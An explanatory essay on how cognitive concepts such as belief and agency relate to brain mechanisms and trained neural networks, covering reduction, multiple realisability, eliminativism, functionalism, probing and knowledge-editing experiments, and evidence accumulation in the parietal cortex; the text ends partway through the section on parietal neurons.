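# Reduction, implementation or interpretation: how concepts such as belief and agency relate to brains and neural networks

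## Cognitive concepts, neural mechanisms and trained networks

People describe one another's minds with everyday concepts such as belief, desire, intention, attention and memory. Francken and Slors (2019) call these *commonsense cognitive concepts* in *De Nieuwe Neurofilosofie* ("The New Neurophilosophy"), and they also include free will, consciousness and the self. Neuroscientists use many of the same words for what they study in brains, and artificial intelligence researchers have more recently started using them for what goes on inside computer programs.

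A brain consists of cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals, and a description of these cells and signals includes no beliefs. How such a description relates to one in terms of beliefs is an old question in philosophy. It also matters in practice, because anyone who claims to have found a memory in a brain region, or a belief in a language model, has assumed some answer to it, perhaps without noticing.

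### Beliefs, desires and agents

A woman looks out of the window before work and picks up her umbrella. The everyday explanation is that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case or regarding it as true. Belief in this sense involves neither the faith of "I believe in you" nor the hesitation of "I believe so, but check". Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. A desire is the state of wanting something to be the case.

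Beliefs and desires produce action together. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the usual rule of thumb is that a person who wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about will perform that action, all else being equal. The belief that it will rain is therefore not tied to any single behaviour. A woman who believes it will rain may leave her umbrella at home because she enjoys getting wet, or because she wants to stay dry but thinks the umbrella has a hole in it.

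Philosophers call belief and desire *propositional attitudes*, meaning mental states toward a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. Reports of these states have the form "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. If a woman believes that it will rain and a farmer hopes that it will rain, they have different attitudes toward the same proposition. If the day stays sunny, she has made a mistake, while he is disappointed but has made none.

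Most of what a person believes is not on her mind at any given moment. She believes that Paris is the capital of France even while she is asleep. Philosophers call a lasting belief like this *dispositional* (or *standing*), and they call a belief *occurrent* while it is active. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), suggests calling the active state a "judgment". If a woman hears a forecast of rain at night and doesn't think about it again until she reaches the front door in the morning, her belief about the rain lasts all night, but her judgment at the door lasts only a second.

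An *agent*, in the most general sense, is a being with the capacity to act. That could cover almost anything, since acid acts on metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* therefore sets out the narrower use that is standard in philosophy, in which an agent is a being that can act intentionally. An agent can also do things unintentionally. If someone turns on a light and so alerts a burglar she knew nothing about, alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

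The most widely held theory of intentional action is causal. It holds that an action is intentional when the right mental states (beliefs, desires, intentions) bring it about in the right way. Someone who deliberately picks up an umbrella on her way to the office meets this condition. If the umbrella had caught on her coat and come along by accident, she would not have taken it intentionally. An *intention* here is the state of being set on doing something, and many philosophers now think that no combination of beliefs and desires amounts to one. Some also recognise a more basic kind of agency in organisms too simple to have beliefs.

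### Capacities, tasks and mechanisms

Neuroscientists study *capacities*, which are things a person or animal can do, such as perceive depth, learn, remember or hold back a movement. They seldom start with a single belief held by one person. Researchers usually define a capacity by its function, meaning its inputs and outputs. For example, *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) cites a broad definition of memory that applies even to sea slugs. Under this definition, a system has memory if experiencing a particular stimulus changes something inside it and that change alters how it responds later.

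Nobody can observe a capacity directly, so experimenters need a *task* that requires a subject to use the capacity and yields something to measure. Francken and colleagues work through the stop signal task, the standard measure of response inhibition, which is the capacity to cancel an action already under way. The subject learns to press a key whenever, say, a face appears. On some trials a stop signal follows the face, and she must not press. The experimenter varies when the signal comes. If it comes early, stopping is easy. The later it comes, the more often the process that prepares the key press finishes before the process that should stop it, and the subject presses by mistake.

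The experimenter uses the pattern of errors to estimate how long stopping takes, because a successful stop leaves no key press to time. Researchers treat a short stopping time as a sign of good inhibition, and associate poor scores with impulsiveness and attention deficit disorder. Both the estimate and its interpretation assume that the subject tends to press, that she perceives the signal and connects it with not pressing, and that she then suppresses the tendency. Francken and colleagues call such a set of assumptions a model of the task. Without one, the experimenter could not treat wrong key presses as evidence about inhibition.

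A *mechanism* is what produces the capacity. *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* adopts the philosopher William Bechtel's definition, which describes a mechanism by its component parts, the operations those parts perform, and the way the whole is organised. A car can move because its engine turns energy into motion, its transmission passes that motion to the wheels, and the wheels push against the road. Someone who knows the parts and how they work together can work out what would happen if one of them were different.

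This is much more than a correlation. van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, illustrates the difference with a car's speedometer, whose pointer predicts the car's speed very well but doesn't make the car move. Similarly, a brain region might be active whenever people stop themselves from acting without contributing to the stopping. If an experimenter then disturbs the region and people get worse at stopping, she learns that the region matters, but she still doesn't know how its cells bring the stopping about. van Bree calls both findings "premechanistic". They narrow down where and when the mechanism operates, and he complains that neuroscientists too often use the word "mechanism" for results that go no further.

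### Trained networks, probes and interventions

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small units arranged in *layers*. Each unit takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes the answer on. Say a unit receives the numbers 3 and 1, and its weights are 0.5 and −1. The sum is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A common rule is to pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero, so this unit passes on 0.5, which is called its *activation*.

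During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, gets its weights largely from training to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations differ for every input and last only as long as the network needs them. Chalmers suggests that a network would encode dispositional (lasting) attitudes in its weights and occurrent (passing) ones in its activations. This leaves open whether networks have such attitudes at all.

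The activations of one layer form a list of numbers, or *vector*. If a layer has only two units, each vector can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the first activation on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Real layers have thousands of units, too many to draw, but the same geometry applies, and researchers call the result *activation space*. A *direction* in that space describes how to move from one point to another, such as "one step right, one step down".

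Now imagine a network with a two-unit layer, and suppose that four sentences produce these activations:

| Sentence | First unit | Second unit | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Snow is white | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Paris is in Italy | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Snow is black | 4 | 6 | −2 |

Neither unit separates the true sentences from the false ones by itself. In the first column, the false sentence about snow has a higher number than the true sentence about Paris, and in the second column, the true sentence about snow has a higher number than the false one about Paris. Subtracting the second number from the first separates them perfectly, because the result is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones. This rule is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. Researchers can find such a rule by collecting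 sentences labelled true or false and using a simple learning procedure to find the combination of activations that best separates them. They then test the probe on new sentences.

On the graph paper, this probe picks out the direction "one step right, one step down". Moving a point in that direction raises the probe's score. Moving it three steps right and three steps up takes it from the sentences about Paris to the sentences about snow without changing the score. In this toy network, one direction correlates with truth and another with subject matter.

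A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about truth, but not that the rest of the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers *intervene* by changing the activations while the network is running and observing the output. For example, moving "Paris is in Italy" from (1, 3) two steps right and two steps down puts it at (3, 1), the point for "Paris is in France". If the network then treats the sentence as true, for instance by answering "yes" when asked whether it is correct, later layers were relying on that direction. If the output doesn't change, the probe found information that the network computes but doesn't use, at least for this purpose.

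Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, published in 2023, on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Using probes, the researchers could identify from the network's activations which squares held black tiles and which held white ones. They then changed the activation pattern for a black tile on one square to the pattern for a white tile. The network's next moves suited a board with a white tile on that square better than the actual board.

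Another kind of intervention, *activation patching*, copies activations from one run of a network into another. Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". In a second run, they corrupted the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer produced "Paris", then copied in the original activations a few at a time to see which restored the answer. Activations in the last layer before the output mattered most, as one would expect, followed by certain activations in a middle layer.

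An experimenter can read every number in a neural network and set any of them to any value. Neuroscientists can stimulate or silence parts of a brain, but much more crudely. Even if a direction in a network passes both the probe and the intervention tests, whether it deserves a name like "belief" also depends on how cognitive concepts relate to mechanisms.

### Reduction, implementation and interpretation

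The woman with the umbrella will do for all three of the relations that philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed.

*Reduction* is the claim that a cognitive kind, such as belief, is identical to a kind of neural process or derivable from one. On this view, a person's belief that it will rain is a certain state of their neurons, much as water is H2O, and neuroscientists with a complete theory could identify that state.

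*Implementation* is the relation between a function defined without reference to any particular mechanism and the mechanism that carries it out. For example, a person's belief that it will rain is whatever state is caused by forecasts and dark clouds and, combined with her wish to stay dry, leads her to take an umbrella. Neurons carry out this function in her, but something else might do so in another creature.

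*Interpretation* is the use of a concept to describe a process or system because that concept makes the best sense of it, when the process alone does not determine which concept to use. "She believes that it will rain" makes good sense of a person's brain activity and of what she does at the door, but her brain activity alone does not rule out "she suspects that it will rain" or "she is playing safe".

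Francken and Slors proposed in 2019 that neuroscience needs to relate cognitive concepts to brain processes through interpretation, and that people choose the concept for a given process through a continuing negotiation between common sense, philosophy and neuroscience. This raises a question about AI systems, whose activations researchers can measure and alter at will. Could such measurements alone ever establish that a network believes or wants something, or would people still have to choose the concept, and on what grounds?

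## Reduction of cognitive concepts to brain processes, and elimination

Philosophers' usual model of a reduction comes from physics. An old law, PV = NkT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas, where N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. Mechanics implies that PV = ⅔NE for a gas of tiny particles bouncing off the walls of a container, where E is the average kinetic energy per molecule. Temperature doesn't appear in this second equation, so the old law can't follow from it by logic alone. A further statement, E = (3/2)kT, has to connect the two vocabularies. Substituting it into the second equation gives the old law.

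Weiskopf's *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience* describes the general account of reduction that the philosopher Ernest Nagel built on this pattern. In this account, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's, given some background conditions and a set of *bridge laws* that link the terms of the two theories.

Suppose psychologists had a law that anyone who believes it will rain and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. To reduce this law, neuroscientists would need three bridge laws: a person has the belief exactly when her brain is in state N1, she has the desire exactly when it is in state N2, and she takes the umbrella exactly when her motor system goes through process M. If they also knew a neural law by which N1 and N2 together produce M, they could derive the psychological law.

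These bridge laws might state only that N1 always accompanies the belief. *Type identity* is the stronger claim that the belief and N1 are a single kind of state with two names.

We can explain what one woman did one morning without either claim. A neuroscientist with perfect instruments might trace the whole sequence, from the light striking her retina to her fingers closing on the handle. That would explain one instance, but to reduce the belief that it will rain as a kind, the neuroscientist would have to show what her neurons have in common with those of everyone else who has ever held that belief.

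### Multiple realisability

Hilary Putnam doubted in 1967 that there was any such common feature, using pain as his example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* lists the creatures he had in mind, including humans and other mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and octopuses. If type identity is true, all of them must share some physical-chemical state whenever they are in pain, and lack it whenever they aren't.

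The encyclopedia gives the argument two premises. The first is that every mental kind can be realised by distinct physical kinds. A physical state *realises* a mental one if being in the physical state puts the creature in the mental state. The second is that a mental kind that can be realised by distinct physical kinds is not identical to any of them. It follows that no mental kind is identical to a physical kind. The argument is valid, so a defender of type identity has to reject a premise. The first premise is stronger than Putnam needed, because a single counterexample refutes the theory that *every* mental kind is a neural kind.

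Jerry Fodor turned the point against Nagel's bridge laws in "Special Sciences" (1974). His best-known example is money. Economists have a law, Gresham's law, about when bad money drives out good, but money can be silver, paper or shells. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The laws of a science such as economics or psychology connect kinds that the science recognises.
2. To reduce such a law, one must link each of its kinds to a physical kind.
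3. The physical things that realise one of these kinds may have nothing physically important in common, so the best available link is to a long list: silver *or* paper *or* shells, and so on.
4. A list of this sort is not a physical kind, and a generalisation about it is not a physical law.
5. So the law does not reduce, even though every single payment is a physical event.

In 1992 Jaegwon Kim accepted that pain has different physical realisers in different species, and he restricted the bridge laws to each species. Human pain would reduce to one neural state and octopus pain to another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, he reversed the argument from multiple realisability. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A geologist who has tested a thousand pieces of jadeite has learned little about nephrite, so she shouldn't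 trust generalisations about jade as such. Kim argued that if pain's realisers are that different, then pain as such is no more a scientific kind than jade is, and psychologists should study each species' pain separately.

Kim's reply requires a mental state to be realised in the same way throughout a species. That is plausible for pain but much less so for the belief that it will rain, which people acquire in different ways and connect with different things. If two people's brains realise the belief differently, Kim needs a bridge law for each of them, and if one person's brain reorganises itself over the years, he needs several for that person. As the laws become more specific, he eventually returns to explaining individual instances of the belief.

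William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale challenged the first premise in 1999. They argued that philosophers had compared psychology and neuroscience at different grains. A philosopher who says that humans and octopuses both feel hunger is using a very coarse psychological category, since the two animals seek and eat food quite differently. She then describes their nervous systems in fine detail and finds that they differ. If she had used the same grain for psychology and neuroscience, the mismatch might have disappeared. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists routinely identify the same brain areas in different species and learn about human brains from monkeys. *Neuroscience and multiple realization* (2009) disputes that brain maps undermine multiple realisation. Two animals could have the same brain area and still differ in how its cells carry out its function.

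The point about grain is a good one, but it helps the reductionist less than it seems to, because a match she gets by coarsening or refining either description partly reflects her choices. Mismatches also occur within a single species. Psychologists distinguish memory for general facts, for particular episodes and for one's own life. Weiskopf describes brain-imaging work in which retrieving each of the three engaged a common network that included the left hippocampus. A defender of type identity could say that these are one kind of memory, but then psychologists would lose distinctions that they drew from evidence about behaviour and brain damage.

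Some cognitive kinds may still reduce to brain processes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that water is not multiply realisable and that memory probably is. That seems about right, and beliefs with a particular content seem less likely to reduce than memory in general.

### Elimination

Putnam and Fodor took the failure of reduction to show that psychology has its own subject matter, but Paul Churchland took it as a reason to think that everyday psychology is false. His *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) treats people's ordinary assumptions about beliefs and desires as a theory, which philosophers call *folk psychology*. Like any theory, it may be wrong. Churchland argued that it explains little about sleep, learning or mental illness, and that it has barely changed since the ancient Greeks. He also argued that it fits badly with physics, biology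 and neuroscience, which fit well with one another. He concluded that neuroscience will probably replace it, and that people will then say beliefs never existed, as chemists now say of *phlogiston*, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off.

He also answered Fodor, by comparison with alchemy. An alchemist could have protected his spirits and essences from modern chemistry by saying that they were abstract functional states that many different substances could realise. Nobody would accept this as a defence of alchemy, so a theory's irreducibility doesn't count in its favour unless there is some independent reason to think the theory is true.

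Defenders of folk psychology claim such a reason, since people use it all day to predict one another and no rival predicts them nearly as well. The gaps that Churchland listed also count against folk psychology only if it was supposed to fill them. Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, thinks it plausible that everyday talk about beliefs was never meant to explain how people learn.

Even if folk psychology is mostly false, it doesn't follow that beliefs don't exist. When Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, he did not show that there were no planets. The case for elimination therefore needs a way to distinguish theories that are wrong about real things from theories about things that don't exist. Stephen Stich, who had defended elimination himself, came to think this was its weak spot. *Do True Believers Exist?* considers two theories of what a word refers to. On the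 first, a word refers to whatever fits nearly all of the claims made in the theory that uses it, so a few mistakes would be enough to imply that almost anything scientists now believe in doesn't exist. On the second, it refers to whatever people were in contact with when they introduced it, however badly they described it, so phlogiston exists, because it was oxygen. Stich came to suspect that no theory of reference settles such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false.

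A more radical defence denies that folk psychology is about the brain's inner workings. In *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, Dewhurst argues that folk psychology is for interpreting and predicting the behaviour of whole persons, so it need not compete with neuroscience. Daniel Dennett's answer to elimination is similar. But if folk psychology does make claims about inner states, neuroscientists could still refute it, and a 1990 paper explained how.

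### Two small networks

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if neural networks of a certain sort turn out to be the right account of human memory, then there are no beliefs. They leave open whether that account is right.

Ramsey and colleagues argue that folk psychology requires beliefs to be *functionally discrete*. It makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap and had forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator, whether or not this ever happens. It also makes sense to ask which of a person's beliefs played a role on a given occasion. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. The butler claims to have slept at the hotel and come back on the train, and Clouseau concludes that he is lying. Clouseau may have reasoned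 from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and according to folk psychology there is a fact about which. Beliefs must also have a content (such as that the keys are in the refrigerator) and have effects because of that content. Ramsey and colleagues call this combination of features *propositional modularity*.

Older computer models of memory fit this picture, because they gave each proposition its own node or string of symbols, which a programmer could delete. Ramsey and colleagues built a network, Network A, in which propositions had no separate nodes or strings. It had 16 input units, four hidden units (units between input and output) and one output unit. They trained it on 16 propositions, ten true and six false. They encoded each proposition as 16 binary digits, so that "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111, with the first half standing for dogs and the second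 for fur. An output near 1 meant "true" and an output near 0 meant "false". Training stopped once every true proposition scored above 0.9 and every false one below 0.1. The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 73 numbers: 68 weights and five constants, one for each hidden or output unit. Every answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number helps store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the stored proposition that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer.

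They trained Network B in the same way on 17 propositions, the original 16 plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new proposition, whereas in an older model one could point to the addition. Both networks encode that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists, yet Ramsey and colleagues find nothing that the weights and units of all these networks have in common. If human memory works like this, "people who believe that dogs have fur" is not a scientific kind. Putnam had made nearly the same observation about pain but drew the opposite conclusion.

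One objection is that each proposition has its own pattern of hidden activations, and this pattern could be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, whereas the pattern exists only while the network is processing that proposition. A standing disposition to produce the pattern would last, but they don't see how one such disposition could be active in an inference while another that depends on the same weights stayed inactive. They concede that the networks might contain some hidden discrete code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument.

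Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that the mistake is instead to assume that a representation can have effects of its own only if a separate part of the network represents the proposition. It could have them while spread over many weights. She compares this to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists rightly treat as one thing with a distinct effect, although the complex of chemicals that realises it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Beliefs could likewise be discrete in psychology even if they are spread across the network.

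Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel's reply to the 1990 argument, *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), challenges the assumption that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, everything else they encode must be active too. Their example is a very simple network that, according to Egan, stores a representation in a distributed way but still allows someone to add or delete it individually. A defender of the 1990 argument can answer that whatever is discrete in such a network isn't really distributed, and the dispute is then about what "distributed" means.

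Clark proposes that a belief can be a cause without being a separate part of the system that holds it. Suppose a man sees a car crash and dials 999. He wouldn't have dialled if he hadn't believed there had been a crash, but he would have dialled even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. On Clark's view, that is enough to make the first belief a cause and the second not. Stich replies with the example of Inspector Clouseau, who could reach the same conclusion from a belief about a train or a belief about a hotel. Suppose he actually reasoned from the train belief. Without it, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that the train belief was not a cause. Stich is right about this simple version of the test, but the difference may still be detectable, since someone who could intervene in Clouseau's brain during the inference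 might find that the hotel belief played no part in it.

### Editing single facts in language models

Researchers can now run something like Henry's nap as an experiment. In *knowledge editing*, they alter a trained language model's weights to change its answer to one factual question, without retraining it from scratch. If they edit the model to say that an athlete plays for a new team, its answers to other questions that depend on the team should also change, but its answer about his nationality should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls both the wanted and the unwanted changes *ripple effects*.

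Folk psychology also expects a change in one belief to change some others. As Egan notes, a man who forgets that he unplugged the phone also stops believing that nobody can reach him on it. So discreteness has to mean that editing a fact changes what follows from it and leaves the rest unchanged, not that exactly one answer changes.

A benchmark called RippleEdits tests for this. In early results that *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises, methods that change weights averaged below 50 per cent. *SUIT* (2025) introduces a newer method and compares it with two others, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on 100 single edits about well-known subjects. These are the shares of test questions that the edited models got right:

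| What the question tests | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new fact, with another name for the subject | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Logical consequences of the new fact | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| The new fact combined with a fact about its object | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| The new fact, reached through a different subject | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Other correct answers that should survive, such as existing siblings when the edit adds one | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
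| Facts about the subject's other properties | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

MEMIT did badly even when the question just used another name for the subject, so its other low scores may reflect edits that failed or damaged the model. The results for AlphaEdit and SUIT are more informative, because both methods installed the new fact and kept all the answers in the fifth row. Yet the edited models got 40 to 50 per cent of the questions about the subject's other properties wrong. Some of those answers may have been wrong before the edit, but this is hardly the loss of a single belief, with the others intact, that folk psychology allows for in Henry. The models also missed more than 70 per cent of the logical consequences. By itself that isn't evidence against discreteness, because people miss consequences too, but it raises the question of whether the edit changed anything like a belief, or only the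 response to a certain kind of question.

The numbers should be treated with some caution. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 edits from the same benchmark on two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It scored only the edits that succeeded, which numbered from 18 to 99 depending on the condition. For facts edited successfully under both of the conditions compared, accuracy on logical consequences was the same in each, but this was measured on only nine facts for one model (accuracy 0.33) and eight for the other (0.50).

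Which facts an edit disturbs may matter more than how many. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes damage to other facts about the same person or thing from damage to facts that seem unrelated but have similar activations. It compares facts' activation vectors to measure how close they are and predict where an edit will spread. *Revisiting Ripple Effects* likewise finds that even modest edits can corrupt facts that are close to the edited one or crowded together. This is roughly what one would expect if facts share weights, as Ramsey and colleagues said, but to different degrees.

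A perfectly clean edit, however, wouldn't prove that the model stores facts separately. Network A has 73 adjustable numbers and only 16 answers to get right. Although no part of it stores "Dogs have fur" alone, someone could probably make it reject that proposition and keep the other 15 answers by training it further with that one answer reversed. A large language model has far more room for such adjustments. Locating a fact doesn't prove separate storage either. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, restoring certain activations in a middle layer brought back "Paris". This shows where information about the tower passed on that run, but not whether other facts use the same weights.

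So the editing results count against the claim that questions about single stored facts make no sense in a distributed network, since researchers ask such questions and get answers, though the answers come in degrees. For the facts that current methods can change, Egan is right that an effect can be fairly specific even when its basis is spread over shared weights. The results don't show that beliefs are as discrete as folk psychology assumes. They also don't settle Clouseau's case, because an edit only shows whether a fact can be changed alone. To learn whether a model reached a conclusion from its belief about the hotel or its belief about the train, an experimenter would have to intervene on each while the model was drawing the inference.

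## Implementation of cognitive functions by mechanisms

A thermostat may contain a strip of metal that bends as it cools, or a microchip that reads a sensor. People call both devices thermostats because both turn the heating on when the room gets cold. Putnam's alternative to type identity, *functionalism*, treats pain in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the doctrine that a state is a thought, a desire or a pain because of its role in the system it belongs to, whatever the state is made of. This role consists of the state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, behaviour and other mental states. Behaviourists had left out the other mental states and tried to define the belief that it will rain as a disposition to behave in certain ways. This definition fails because a woman who expects rain but enjoys getting wet may not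 behave in those ways.

### Roles and their occupants

The philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into a method. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) begins with a detective who tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. In the detective's story, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names before, so they can learn what the names mean only from the story. If they then find out that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

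Lewis treats the names of mental states like the detective's X, Y and Z. For the woman with the umbrella, a much simplified version of the recipe goes like this:

1. Collect what everyone knows about the states in question. Forecasts and dark clouds tend to cause the belief that it will rain, getting soaked tends to cause the desire to stay dry, and the two together tend to make people take umbrellas.
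2. Replace the names of the mental states with variables: there are states x and y such that forecasts and dark clouds tend to cause x, getting soaked tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to make people take umbrellas. This is a *Ramsey sentence*, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and it contains no mental terms.
3. Define the belief as whatever state occupies the place of x, and the desire as whatever occupies the place of y.
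4. Look for the occupants. If neuroscientists find that brain states N1 and N2 stand in these relations and that nothing else does, then the belief is N1 and the desire is N2.

The last step is a deduction. The belief is by definition whatever occupies a certain role, and according to neuroscience N1 occupies that role, so the belief is N1. Nagel had to add bridge laws as extra statements, whereas Lewis derives them from the definition and the neuroscience. The mental and neural descriptions still differ in meaning. According to Lewis's *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), the mental description picks the state out by its causal role, while the neural one describes the state in detail.

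People can believe indefinitely many propositions, so we couldn't write a separate role for each belief. Lewis therefore suggests a single state of belief that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. He also allows for mistakes. If the detective says Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the guests can still work out who Y is, because one set of people comes close enough to fitting the story. In the same way, a few false platitudes about belief don't matter. But if nothing in the brain comes close to fitting the platitudes, "belief" refers to nothing, and Churchland was right. Lewis admits that it is hard to analyse what counts as close enough, so he hasn't fully escaped the difficulty that troubled Stich. He also thinks the names fail to refer if two sets of states fit equally well.

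This recipe ends in an identity, even though functionalism was supposed to be the alternative to identities. Lewis accepted, as Kim did later, that the identities might differ between species, or even between people. Philosophers call his position *realizer functionalism*. *Role functionalists* follow the same recipe but identify the belief with the higher-level property of having some state or other that occupies the role, so that a human and a Martian with quite different insides can literally share a belief. This raises a puzzle about causes. If N1 already explains why the woman's hand closes on the umbrella, it is unclear what is left for the higher-level property to explain. Talk of implementation fits role functionalism better, since on that view the belief is the function and N1 implements it in this woman.

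### From levels to mechanisms

Neuroscientists can use a role to work out what to look for, but not how the brain fills it. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels of description for any system that processes information. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why. The *algorithmic* level covers the internal representations and the steps that transform them. The *implementational* level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

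At the computational level, a system that adds three numbers, a, b and c, outputs their sum. One algorithm for this adds a and b, then adds c to the result, while another adds b and c, then adds a. Both always give the same answer, so nobody could tell which one the system uses from its inputs and outputs alone. Either algorithm could run on transistors, on beads or in a child's brain.

van Bree combines Marr's levels with the philosophical work on mechanisms. The computation is what needs explaining, and the mechanism that explains it consists of an algorithm together with the parts that carry it out. A list of neurons and their connections is therefore not yet a neural mechanism, and neither is a computer model that ignores the neurons. Having both isn't enough either, because a circuit could produce the right behaviour with an algorithm that the brain doesn't use.

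Philosophers such as Carl Craver and William Bechtel replace the single relation between function and brain with a chain of explanations. In Craver's example, a mouse can learn its way around a pool of water because its hippocampus forms a spatial map. The hippocampus can form the map because its neurons strengthen some of their connections, and the neurons can do this because certain receptor molecules in their membranes become active. At each step, a neuroscientist explains what a whole does by what its parts do and how they fit together. No single step takes the explanation from mind to brain. The explanation in terms of receptors also doesn't replace the one in terms of maps, because a receptor contributes to a map only as part of a cell in a suitably organised hippocampus.

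It is disputed whether this differs from reduction. *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations* (Molina Marchese, 2026) argues that it doesn't. Mechanists take a phenomenon apart, locate the parts in the brain and put them together again in a model. Molina Marchese argues that this requires parts that belong to stable types, and that mechanists end up treating the phenomenon as identical to a type of mechanism, as type identity theory does. He objects to this because he thinks that the mind is irreducible. His reasons are that brain networks change their functions over time and that many different mechanisms can realise one mental state. Mechanists could respond by giving up fixed types and treating their models only as useful descriptions, but he thinks that they would then no longer be offering mechanistic explanations.

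The argument moves too quickly from types of parts to types of phenomena. A watchmaker can explain how a pendulum clock keeps time by pointing to its gears and pendulum, which are types of parts, without claiming that keeping time is the swinging of a pendulum. A quartz watch keeps time without one. Likewise, a neuroscientist can explain a mouse's spatial memory by its NMDA receptors (the receptors in Craver's chain) without identifying spatial memory in general with anything. Molina Marchese does have a point about individual cases, since a mechanist explains *this* mouse's memory entirely by its parts and their organisation, and some people would call that reduction. The clearest remaining difference from reduction is that someone looking for an implementation has to define the function, without mentioning the mechanism, before she can ask what carries it out.

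### Evidence accumulation in the parietal cortex

*Evidence accumulation* is one of the most exactly defined cognitive functions. In one task, a monkey watches flickering dots, some of which drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random. It reports the shared direction by looking at one of two targets. Each moment of motion is only weak evidence of that direction, so the monkey does better if it adds up evidence from many moments before deciding.

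The best rule for adding up the glimpses comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. *A Neural Implementation of Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Kira, Yang and Shadlen, 2015) describes it as accumulating evidence in units of log odds until the total reaches a positive or negative criterion. Suppose each glimpse is three times as likely under one direction as under the other. A glimpse that favours "right" adds the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and one that favours "left" subtracts 1.1. If the monkey stops when the odds reach 9 to 1, its criterion is 2.2 in either direction. If the glimpses favour right, left, right and right, the total goes 1.1, 0, 1.1, 2.2, and the monkey chooses right. A continuous version with random noise, the *drift-diffusion model*, predicts both how often the monkey chooses correctly and how long it takes.

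Whatever fills this role should keep a running total of the evidence, rise faster when the motion is stronger, and trigger the choice at a fixed level. Neurons in the *lateral intraparietal area* (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements, seem to fit. Each responds mainly to one region of space, and experimenters put one of the targets there. A 2012 review, *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, describes how the neuron's firing rate ramps up before an eye movement to that target. The rate climbs more steeply for stronger motion and reaches the same level regardless of motion strength just before the eyes move.

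These ramps, however, were averages over many trials, and a neuron that jumps abruptly on each trial can also produce a ramp when averaged. If a neuron jumps once per trial from 20 to 50 spikes per second, at 200 milliseconds on one trial, 400 on the next and 600 on a third, its average rate is 20 at first, then 30, then 40, then 50. With hundreds of trials, these steps become a smooth ramp. Such a neuron doesn't hold a running total, and might only register a decision that other neurons have made.

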